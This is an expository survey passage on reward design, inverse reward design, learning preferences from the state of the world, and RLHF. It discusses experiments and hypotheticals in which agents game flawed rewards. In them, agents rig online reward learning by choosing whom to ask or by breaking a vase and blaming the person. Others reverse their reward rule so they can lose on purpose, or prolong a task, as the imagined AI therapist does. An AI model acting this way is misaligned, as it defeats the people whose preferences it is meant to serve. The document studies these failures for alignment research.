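In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To observe the process, the researchers gave one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates an hour each with Hungry-Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues had used. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward value for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The stated goal was to keep the agent fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward of one point for each step without hunger would have worked with every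 available algorithm, yet 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate.

The researchers then computed near-optimal behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the simple reward did. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave the agent 0.5 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. This worked when the food was a short walk away, but when it was far away the agent collected more reward by staying hungry.

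Inverse reward design can partly accommodate the drop from 83% to 47%, because it assumes that a reward works in the layouts its designer watched but may fail in others. The grid's layout changed at random with each new training run, and participants tried about four rewards on average, so many of them probably saw only a few of the 12 layouts. But the instructions covered every layout. An agent that treated all 12 as the training environment would find that some of these rewards keep the creature at the water and conclude that the designer wanted it there. The 17% of rewards that failed even in the easiest layouts are a worse problem, because the inference would still go wrong if the training environment were restricted to those layouts.

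Many of the failures had a common cause. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was in itself, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being fed and watered was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward function gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best plan under it was to drink forever. Lowering β does not correct a systematic bias like this. But an agent that accounted for the bias could treat the four numbers as ratings of states, and so learn from even a failed reward function.

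Participants also overfitted their rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that beat their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that kept an agent fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 training episodes and submitted one that kept it fed for 1,031 with the same algorithm. Some of the 15 may have lost little, because the test for overfitting was fairly lenient and required a difference of only 20,000 steps, or four per episode.

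Overfitting of this kind makes Rob more likely to misread a proxy if he works out φ̃ with a different learner from the one Alice watched. In simulations, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple learner did with them, then ranked them again after changing how heavily the learner discounted later rewards. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

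These results all come from one small task in which the researchers supplied the goal. They show how often experts fail to express a goal they have been given, but not how well people do when they also have to work out what they want.

### Giving designers a score

If designers struggle to tell a good reward from a bad one, a better check might make them more reliable. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose one called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of some behaviours with the ranking implied by a reward function:

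score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a reward gives a self-driving car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that risk ranks one of the six pairs differently, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

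In one study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, trying to match an expert's preferences. Seeing the score raised their rate of picking rewards that trained good agents by 41%. It also cut their reported mental workload by a factor of 1.5, and 82% preferred having it.

Because choosing a reward is easier than writing one, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. In this task, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. Everyone saw the total reward that their current weights gave each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63%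 of the time, while agents trained on the other five's rewards did so 20% of the time. Participants reported a 30% lower workload with the score.

With five people and a reported standard error of 0.20, an average of 20% implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. A single value of β describes such a group badly, which is another reason for Rob to allow for a careless designer.

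The score saved little labour. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it, so the researchers developed a version that trains a reward model directly on the expert's comparisons. This version matched or beat the standard training method on three control tasks, and it captured different driving styles better in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, would replace trial and error. A designer lists fundamental objectives, finds measurable quantities that reflect them, and then answers "would you rather" questions that narrow down the weights. Each answer rules out every set of weights that conflicts with it, so one mistaken answer could eliminate the true weights. The paper proves how many questions the method needs but does not test it on people.

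Better checks would justify a higher β, but they cover only the behaviour that someone has compared.

### Standard rewards and strange gaits

Robotics benchmarks usually come with a reference reward, which people use to train agents and often to grade them. Because many researchers have used these rewards, they might seem safer than one written in an hour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, includes a check on whether high-scoring behaviour looks like what people would expect.

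Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained agents, judging whether each agent had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. The sample included 67 clips from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. In nine of these, the agent earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the humanoid flailed its way forward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

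To rule out a quirk of the learning algorithm, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned comparable reward. The walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, speed close to one metre per second and low effort, none of which describes a human gait.

In another benchmark, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

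The study had only two raters, both of them authors, but the HumanoidBench result does not depend on fine judgments, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. More importantly, these agents had trained on other rewards, so the results show that the reference rewards fail to separate walking from flailing, but not that the original designers saw flailing and approved of it. As with the lagoon in the boat race, the behaviour was possible in the training environment whether or not anyone had looked for it. If Rob computes φ̃ with a powerful optimiser, he may infer that the designers prefer backward hopping when they had only ever watched weaker agents.

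Even a designer who watches the right behaviour can miss what is wrong with it. On tabletop manipulation tasks, the raters' judgments of success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score. On the assistive tasks, the correlation was only 0.36, partly because a video does not show how hard a robot is pressing. The assumption that designers do well in training is therefore more plausible for tasks where failure is visible.

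### When a language model is the designer

A language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the rewards for every training run in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Most of the methods the paper compares follow the same loop. The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code, a computer trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best reward based on the results. A typical search in the study trained 40 agents. The paper reports that rewards from such systems usually far outperform those written by people.

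When the designer is a language model, what an agent can infer from a proxy depends largely on how the system chooses between rewards. Eureka, an influential early system, keeps the reward whose agent scores highest on the benchmark, so an agent working backwards from that reward would learn about the benchmark score. RDA instead uses a model that can read images to rate frames from each agent's behaviour, so working backwards would reveal what that model rates highly. REvolve, as originally designed, asks people to compare videos, and one version of Text2Reward revises the reward using people's written comments. In systems like these, the final reward provides new evidence about human preferences because a person has judged the resulting behaviour.

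The task description is also evidence of what someone wants, but it can already be missing details when the model starts work. In the paper's example, the objective is to hold a cube at a target height for two seconds, but the description says only to lift it and hold it at a green marker. An agent that can read both the description and the code should treat the description as the person's statement and the code as the model's interpretation of it.

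The experiments also support one premise of inverse reward design, that the numbers in a proxy matter less than the behaviour they produce. The search found rewards that trained better agents without recovering the reference reward, which the benchmark's designers had written. The researchers measured the distance between the generated rewards and the reference reward over five rounds of revision. Across 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance fell significantly in one case and rose significantly in ten. Closeness to the reference reward also did not predict the benchmark score.

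The right β for such a designer is less clear. A system that trains 40 agents and keeps the best chooses reliably by its own measure, which suggests a high value, but that measure can be poor. On high-scoring agents, the image-reading model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Rewards from one language model may also share its misconceptions. If they do, counting each as independent evidence would repeat the mistake of counting Alice's copied proxy twice. The study used only one model to write rewards, so it cannot show how much their errors overlap.

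### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a reward must contain if designers will have no chance to repair it.

Their model has a set of outcomes, a set of policies, and an environment that determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer conveys some information about the true reward, which determines a proxy. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and maximises the proxy. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning they score outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

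A catastrophe is any performance below a chosen threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value achieved by a fully informed agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. This value is close to zero, because such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

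The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward for performance to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D(v, u)

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The threshold is v, and u is the value from maximising an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ. D grows as u approaches zero, which happens when good outcomes are rare. Dividing by p makes the requirement larger because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so must identify enough good ones to cover the possibilities.

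Suppose v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of them. But the theorem requires only enough information to pick out some safe outcome, which is far less than a full description if safe outcomes are reasonably common. The argument therefore works only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

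It also needs several other conditions:

- **Separate values.** The true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. The paper relaxes this by grouping outcomes that share a value, and argues that the requirement can stay just as large if similar outcomes are also attainable in the same circumstances.
- **No link between value and attainability.** Knowing what people want gives no clue about which outcomes the agent can bring about.
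- **A fixed reward.** The designer supplies all the information before the agent learns about its environment.
- **Extreme capability.** The agent finds the policy that is best by the proxy.

Alice's rewards violate the first condition, because a single weight on lava determines the value of every path that crosses it. With three candidate rewards, fewer than two bits of information would identify the right one, but this assumes that the true reward is among the three.

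If the conditions hold, inferring a distribution over rewards is not enough to make the theorem inapplicable. An agent that maximises the average of its candidate rewards still has one fixed reward, and inference cannot extract more information than the designer provided. The theorem does not cover a rule such as "stand still when unsure", because that rule concerns what the agent does.

The paper describes two ways to reduce the risk. The first is to limit how hard the agent optimises. The agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from harmless, uninformed behaviour. Under mild conditions, for any amount of information in the proxy, however small, there is some proxy and some λ for which this agent does better than the harmless behaviour alone. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but not how to find it. Developers already do something similar when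 they keep a language model close to its original version during further training.

The second is to let the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, including by asking them, as in assisted reward design. The researchers leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

### When two designs disagree

An agent that keeps learning will collect evidence from several sources, and some of it will conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. If an agent infers her preferences from both her words and her behavior, at least one of those inferences rests on a bad assumption, and the agent does not know which.

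Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule prescribes for independent evidence, can produce unjustified confidence. Suppose Alice writes two proxies for the original map, one that leads to path A and one that leads to path B. The evidence looks evenly balanced, but with β = 1, Rob gives r1 and r2 a probability of 49.5% each and r3 only 1%, so he is 99% sure that she prefers path A. A is 3 points better than B under r1 and r2, while B is 7 points better than A under r3. One of the two proxies must be wrong, and Rob assumes that Alice is more likely to make a mistake when less is at stake, so he favours r1 and r2. If that assumption is wrong, he has no good reason to conclude that she prefers A.

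Multitask inverse reward design treats the conflict as a reason to be less certain. It takes two input rewards and generates candidate true rewards as follows:

1. Draw a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of paths, a share b of them from an agent following the first reward and the rest from an agent following the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set.
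4. Repeat with a new b to build up a distribution.

For Rob, a set with 90% A paths and 10% B paths yields a reward that puts A about 2.2 points ahead. Other draws favour B, and if b is as likely to be low as high, neither path has an advantage overall.

Each candidate reward leads to a mixture of the behaviours that the two inputs would produce, so an agent optimising any candidate does no worse on average, by the true reward, than it would with the worse of the two inputs. If both inputs agree about some aspect of behaviour, such as using soap to wash dishes, all the candidates preserve it and the agent does not need to ask about it. But both inputs can make the same mistake, and the method then makes the agent certain of it.

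Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but cannot reverse any of these steps. The agent weighed the reward from each action against the options it would destroy:

score of an action = expected reward − λ × average loss of future reward across the candidates

In one test, the first input reward strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. Adding the two rewards led the agent to make one of the preferred dishes straight away. With multitask inverse reward design, it made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible, and then had reason to stop and find out more.

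Dough rules out pasta, however. If each weight in the inputs might be wrong independently of the others, the true reward could be one under which only pasta matters. A variant of the method allows for this by also simulating agents that follow every combination of the two inputs' weights. With that variant, the agent left the flour alone, which kept all three dishes possible but made no progress on any of them, including the two that the inputs most strongly favoured. The researchers present this as an unavoidable trade-off: the more possible errors an agent guards against, the less its evidence helps it to act.

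Another test varied how strongly the two inputs favoured cake and toast. Both versions of the method were less likely than the alternatives to let the stronger reward override the weaker one. But they sometimes led the agent to do nothing when making dough would have been safe, because the inverse reinforcement learning step gave dough a negative value that neither input contained.

The tests used one small grid with known dynamics, and each candidate reward requires its own round of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation in a realistic setting. The guarantee also allows a catastrophe under the mixture if a very capable agent would cause one under the worse of the two rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that an agent moving to a new environment needs a distribution that includes the true reward, which their basic method does not ensure.

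## Should states that nobody designed for training also count as evidence?

So far, Rob's evidence has come from people who meant to instruct a robot, whether by writing a reward, answering a question or choosing a test map. Shah and colleagues argue that people also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they have lived and worked. This matters most in places like Rob's deployment map, which Alice didn't design but where people may have been walking for years.

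Suppose the map has the lava shortcut and the dirt detour from earlier, and fresh footprints follow the detour. If the walker shared Alice's true reward and chose by the exponential rule with β = 1, the footprints make Rob about 95% sure of r2. Alice's second proxy made him equally sure, but the footprints do so without anyone having to think of lava in advance.

### Why an intact vase is informative

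*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the idea in terms of effort. If keeping a vase intact takes effort, Alice will do it only if her reward favours intact vases, so an intact vase is evidence that she wants it that way. Dust settles on the vase under almost any reward, so a dusty vase is weak evidence that she likes dust.

Their algorithm, reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP), turns this into a calculation:

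1. Assume that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived, choosing her actions by the exponential rule.
2. For a candidate reward, find the probability of every history that ends in the state the robot now sees, and add these probabilities up.
3. Adjust the reward's weights to increase the total, and repeat until it stops rising.
4. Add the result to the reward that the designer specified, with a number λ setting the balance between the two.

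An invented example shows what the second step does. The vase stands on the short way across a room, and the long way costs Alice one extra step. Either she doesn't mind breaking the vase, or a breakage would cost her 5 points. For simplicity, she treats each crossing as a separate choice. With β = 1, she takes the long way 27% of the time if she doesn't mind and 98% of the time if she does. Starting from even odds, a robot that finds the vase intact would reason as follows:

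| Crossings so far | Chance of an intact vase if she doesn't mind | Chance if she does | Probability that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.947 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.834 | 0.999998 |

Only one history leaves the vase intact, but several can leave it broken. If the robot finds it broken after three crossings, it can't tell which crossing did the damage, so it adds up the probabilities for all three. If Alice doesn't mind, these are 0.731, 0.197 and 0.053, a total of 0.981. If she does mind, the total is 0.053. The robot therefore becomes 95% sure that she doesn't mind.

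If the vase were placed so that breaking it would take Alice ten steps out of her way, she would leave it intact more than 99.99% of the time even if she didn't care about it, so the robot's belief would stay at one half. A state can shift belief only if the two rewards would have led people to leave different states behind, which resembles the limit on proxies.

### Tests in small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds whose rules and relevant features the robot already knew. A robot with only its specified reward broke the vase on its way to the purple door, but it went round the vase when the inferred reward was added. The robot also learned to spare a toy train. It inferred some things to do as well. It inferred from a basket of apples beside a tree that Alice had been picking them, so it picked apples too. In another room, Alice had recently put a battery into the train,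 and the robot learned to deliver one. A robot that only minimised its effect on the room would have had a reason not to use up the battery.

The method failed when the vase was far from Alice's likely routes, for the reason given above. The robot did better in this case when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then also considered starting points from which her shortest path ran through the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

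The robot also has to assume a value for T. When Shah and colleagues set it too low, the robot stayed unsure of Alice's preferences, because one or two actions could have served many goals. When they set it too high, the robot still learned what to leave alone, since a vase that survives longer is better evidence of care. But it got worse at learning what to do, because two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that Alice hardly wants apples. The battery was even harder to explain, because Alice would have had to wait until about the 98th step to use it, and hardly any reward would lead her to do that.

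RLSP keeps only the reward that best fits the state. For the distant vase, that reward puts a weight near zero on breakage, the same as if Alice had shown that she didn't mind it. Inverse reward design would leave open whether she minds, and a cautious planner could then go round the vase. The weakness is in RLSP and not in the evidence, since an agent could compute a full distribution over rewards from a state, as in the table.

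### A neural-network version

Listing every possible history is feasible only in a tiny world, so Lindner, Shah and colleagues sample histories instead in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Their version, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action led to a given state and another to predict the state before that action. It uses both to simulate backwards from the observed state. It then simulates forwards from the reconstructed starting point, following the behaviour that its current candidate reward would produce, and shifts the reward towards features that were more common in the backward simulations than in the forward ones.

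Suppose the robot sees an intact vase but currently guesses that Alice wants it broken. The backward runs contain an intact vase because they must end in the state the robot saw. In the forward runs, the simulated Alice breaks the vase. The correction therefore raises the reward for an intact vase.

A single state holds too little information to determine the features. A network that learned its own features from that state could assign a reward of 1 to that exact state and 0 to everything else. Lindner and colleagues therefore learn the features separately, by training a network to compress and reconstruct states.

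They tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A program first learned a task using the task's true reward, and Deep RLSP then received one or more snapshots of that program in action. The table gives the true reward each method earned from a single snapshot, averaged over three runs. "Staying similar" is a simple alternative that ignores the past and rewards the agent for resembling the snapshot. GAIL is a standard imitation method, which also received the program's action and the state that followed.

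| Task | Original program | Deep RLSP | Staying similar | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Make a "cheetah" run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Make it run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |

Staying similar to the snapshot was enough for running backwards and worked about twice as well as the full method. Reconstructing the past helped more with unusual skills. From one snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop forwards, though it sometimes fell over, while the simpler alternatives produced nothing similar. It took 50 snapshots to learn a jumping skill well, perhaps because a single snapshot of a body in mid-air could come from many different jumps.

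These experiments differ considerably from inferring preferences from a room that people have lived in. The snapshots included the speed of every joint and came from programs that were good at their tasks. Lindner and colleagues also had to limit the simulated past to ten steps because errors in the backward model build up, whereas people arrange their homes over months or years.

### Is deliberate design a matter of degree?

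The scheme of Jeon and colleagues treats a written reward and a tidy room alike as choices. It also covers many kinds of behaviour in between, which differ in how far the person means to instruct the robot:

| Evidence | What else the person could have done | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | Written a different one | To instruct the robot |
| Demonstration | Shown any other path | To instruct the robot |
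| Push on a robot's arm | Pushed it somewhere else | To change what the robot is doing |
| Pressing the off switch | Let the robot carry on | To prevent immediate harm |
| State of a room | Left it in another state | To live there |

Someone who rushes to switch a robot off is probably not trying to teach it anything, but the robot can still infer that stopping where it was would be better than completing its plan. Jeon and colleagues also treat the person's choice of feedback as evidence. If the person switches the robot off when they could have nudged it, a nudge would probably not have been enough.

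If this is right, there is no sharp line between situations that people designed for training and other situations. Deliberate design does give the agent better knowledge of the options. An engineer can give Rob the map she tested her proxy on, but nobody can list everything Alice might have done in her living room last year. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, a robot may get them wrong and infer a worse reward.

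Even when we know the options, we can model the choice in more than one way. RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in a state. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those histories and treat the state as a single option with that average reward. With the same numbers as before, if the vase is intact after two crossings, the first method makes the robot 93% sure that Alice minds, and the second makes it 82% sure. Only the first method takes into account that three histories end with a broken vase and one ends with it whole.

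### Accident, neglect and constraint

States that nobody chose can mislead an agent. Accidents are the easiest case to handle. If the agent knows that vases gather dust and cats knock things over, its simulated histories will include these events, and it will not attribute them to Alice.

States that result from neglect are harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose a tidy room is worth 3 points to Bob and the effort of tidying subtracts 1. A robot that assumes he had five free evenings would calculate a probability of about 0.00002 that he left the mess every time, compared with 0.21 if he didn't care about tidiness. It would conclude, at odds of nearly 9,000 to one, that Bob doesn't mind the mess. But if he was working every evening, he had no chance to tidy, and the mess is no evidence of whether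 he minds it.

The footprints beside the lava have a similar flaw, because people walk around lava to avoid being burned and might not mind a heatproof robot driving through it. To use the footprints, Rob has to separate what people want for the world from their concern for their own safety. Alice's proxy for a map with lava doesn't raise this problem, because she wrote it about the robot.

People sometimes value a state they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues point out that we want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human activity. Simulating our past behaviour would never reveal how much we depend on it.

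These problems matter more when the agent infers what to do than when it infers what to leave alone. If a robot wrongly infers that Bob likes his mess, it will only fail to clean up, and Bob can tell it to clean. Shah and Krasheninnikov accept that the inferred reward will conflict with such instructions. They added the inferred reward to the instructed one only for convenience, and would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask. They also suggest separating the task Alice was pursuing from the things she wanted to keep unchanged, so that the robot preserves those things without taking over her task. But leaving things alone can also be risky, because a robot that assumes someone meant to put boxes in front of a fire exit will not move them.

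### Means and ends

People also put effort into things they don't value for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook her more vegetables if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and only wants to be healthy. Eating vegetables is a terminal goal (an end in itself) in the first case and an instrumental goal (a means to something else) in the second.

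Marklund and colleagues show that rewarding an agent for the steps as well as the goal can produce the worst possible result, even though it might seem to lead the agent along the same route. Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, an instrumental goal worth −1 per step, and a terminal goal worth M. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal. From there, it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state.

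Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends most of its time in the common state but averages 0.97 points per step. Suppose the proxy gives 5 points for the instrumental goal and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, moving on averages 1.03 points per step and staying at the instrumental goal averages 5, so the agent stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step. Any credit for the instrumental goal above 0.99 points, or about 1% of the value of the terminal goal, is enough to make the agent stay.

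Their main theorem generalises this to any confusion, however slight, between a state's immediate reward and its long-term value. The agent still ends up in the trap if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund and colleagues think other environments are risky in the same way when the agent can rarely revisit the states people really want but can easily remain in an unrewarding state that leads to them.

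A standard way of learning from human choices can produce this confusion. It assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour by the reward within each clip, but people also care about what each clip is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by their long-term value, the method learns that value, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward.

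Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model gave high reward for being close to success. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value short abstentions could keep asking for them indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming.

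Their theorems do not cover learning from the state of the world, but homes and streets are full of things that people put there only as a means to something else. Scaffolding around a house takes effort to put up and may stay for months, yet no one wants it for its own sake. RLSP is especially likely to misinterpret it, because its model assumes that Alice plans only up to the moment the robot arrives, so anything she did for the sake of next month has to look worthwhile already. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method might infer bad rewards when it observes only part of a long plan.

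Written rewards also mix means and ends, as with the thirst penalty in the food-and-water grid. Inverse reward design partly avoids confusing the two, because it interprets a proxy reward by the behaviour it led to in training. If a bonus for an intermediate step led to good behaviour, the agent does not have to conclude that the designer valued the step itself. But the same behaviour is also consistent with the designer valuing the step, so the agent remains unsure until a new situation arises in which the step and the goal call for different behaviour.

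### Whose preferences?

RLSP assumes that one person produced the state. Lindner and colleagues note that in any realistic setting, many people act at once and constrain each other. Suppose one flatmate likes the heating at 16 degrees, another likes it at 22, and they have settled on 19. A robot that models a single occupant would infer that the occupant likes 19 degrees, though neither flatmate does. If the second flatmate had got their way, the thermostat would show 22, and the robot would learn nothing about the first flatmate's preference.

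Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest looking for preferences that people share. People do different tasks in a room, but most of them want the vases left intact. An agent could model many people with different tasks who want the same things left unchanged. This would help more with vases than with thermostats, because people agree less about temperature.

Written rewards do not avoid the question either, because they reflect what the designer wants, which may not be what the user wants. Jeon and colleagues observe that adapting to users takes control away from designers, which may be welcome in a household robot but not in a self-driving car, where designers may need to fix some constraints in advance.

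### States the agent made itself

The case for learning from the state of the world depends on people having shaped it, but once Rob starts work, he shapes it too. If he treated everything he saw as Alice's doing, he could break the vase himself and then take the pieces as evidence that she didn't mind.

He might even have an incentive to do so. After three crossings with the vase still intact, Rob is 98% sure that Alice minds, so he expects to lose 4.9 points if he breaks it and 1 point if he goes the long way round. But if he breaks the vase and then attributes the breakage to her, his belief that she minds falls to 5%, and the expected loss falls to about 0.26 points. If he judges plans by the reward he will believe in afterwards, breaking the vase is the better plan. If he remembers who broke it, he would learn nothing about Alice from the pieces, so he goes round.

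Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that rule out this kind of steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what might happen, is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can uncover but not alter:

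P(R | history) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer from the first parent they ask. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, at 10 points compared with 1 for a doctor.

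| What the parents would say | What the child can do | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Find out the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each gives either answer with equal probability, independently | Change the answer by changing whom to ask, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Choose the answer | Riggable |

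In the last case the child asks the mother. If asking her cost a point under both the banker and the doctor reward, the child would still ask her, because it would get 9 points instead of 1, even though asking the father is better under either reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste, at least after its rewards are suitably relabelled.

An unriggable process can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

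Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a small grid, where the agent had to walk to a parent to ask and each step cost 0.1 points. They took the mother's answer as the correct one. An ordinary learning agent misbehaved in three ways:

- **It asked when it already knew.** The mother was certain to say banker, but the agent walked to her and back before collecting its money, because only hearing the answer would settle its reward. It scored 9.5, when going straight there would have scored 9.9.
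- **It refused to ask.** Both parents were certain to say doctor. By not asking, the agent kept an even split between the two rewards and went for the money. It credited itself with 4.9 points, but its true score was −0.1.
- **It asked the wrong person.** When the answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 points but really averaged 2.45, less than half of the 5.0 it could have earned by going to the mother.

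The proposed remedy is to define the reward by something the agent cannot influence. If someone tells the agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, it can open the envelope but cannot change what was written. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own message. A third version refers to what someone would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so would not help it learn what that message would have been.

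Rob can misread the state a room was in when he arrived, but he can't change what it was. The same is true of Alice's original proxy and the envelope from an hour ago. Inverse reward design and RLSP both learn from this kind of evidence, which people fixed before the agent began to act. Rob does need to record the room before he touches it. For anything that happens later, he has to work out what the room would have looked like without him, which requires a good model of what Alice would have done.

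Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want this protection must work out a great deal in advance. Rob can safely question Alice during deployment if he treats her answers as evidence about a preference she already has and correctly accounts for how his wording affects them. If his rule is to adopt whatever she says, he gains by asking leading questions.

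It is also not enough that a state arose before the robot could influence it. If another robot tidied the room last year, Rob cannot have influenced the result, but the arrangement reflects the other robot's reward rather than Alice's choices. It is evidence of her values only to the extent that she noticed it, could have changed it, and left it alone.

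## Does the idea apply to language models trained on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an important part of training language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People see two responses and choose the one they prefer. A separate neural network, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses, and the developers then train the language model to get high scores. The reward is therefore learned from people's choices rather than written by hand. If the language model acts over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer, people can compare whole sequences of actions.

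RLHF usually assumes that people choose between responses A and B as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R is the hidden reward and β is the person's reliability. This is Alice's exponential rule with two options. RLHF is a special case of reward-rational choice, as Lang, Foote and colleagues point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Like inverse reward design, RLHF treats human choices as evidence about a reward that nobody can observe directly.

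Inverse reward design takes the training environment into account and produces a probability distribution over rewards. RLHF usually produces a single reward model, which scores any text, even text unlike anything people have judged.

### One reward model for every prompt

If someone knew how often people would prefer each possible response to every other, they could work out the hidden reward up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best behaviour. But people can judge only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the ones they judge may leave important differences untested.

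Anca Dragan, a co-author of *Inverse Reward Design* who later moved to Google DeepMind, discusses this problem in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). One of her examples is a model that puts emojis everywhere because people liked answers with a few. Suppose that in the comparisons, useful answers always contain one emoji and useless answers contain none. With β = 1, these three rewards fit the choices equally well:

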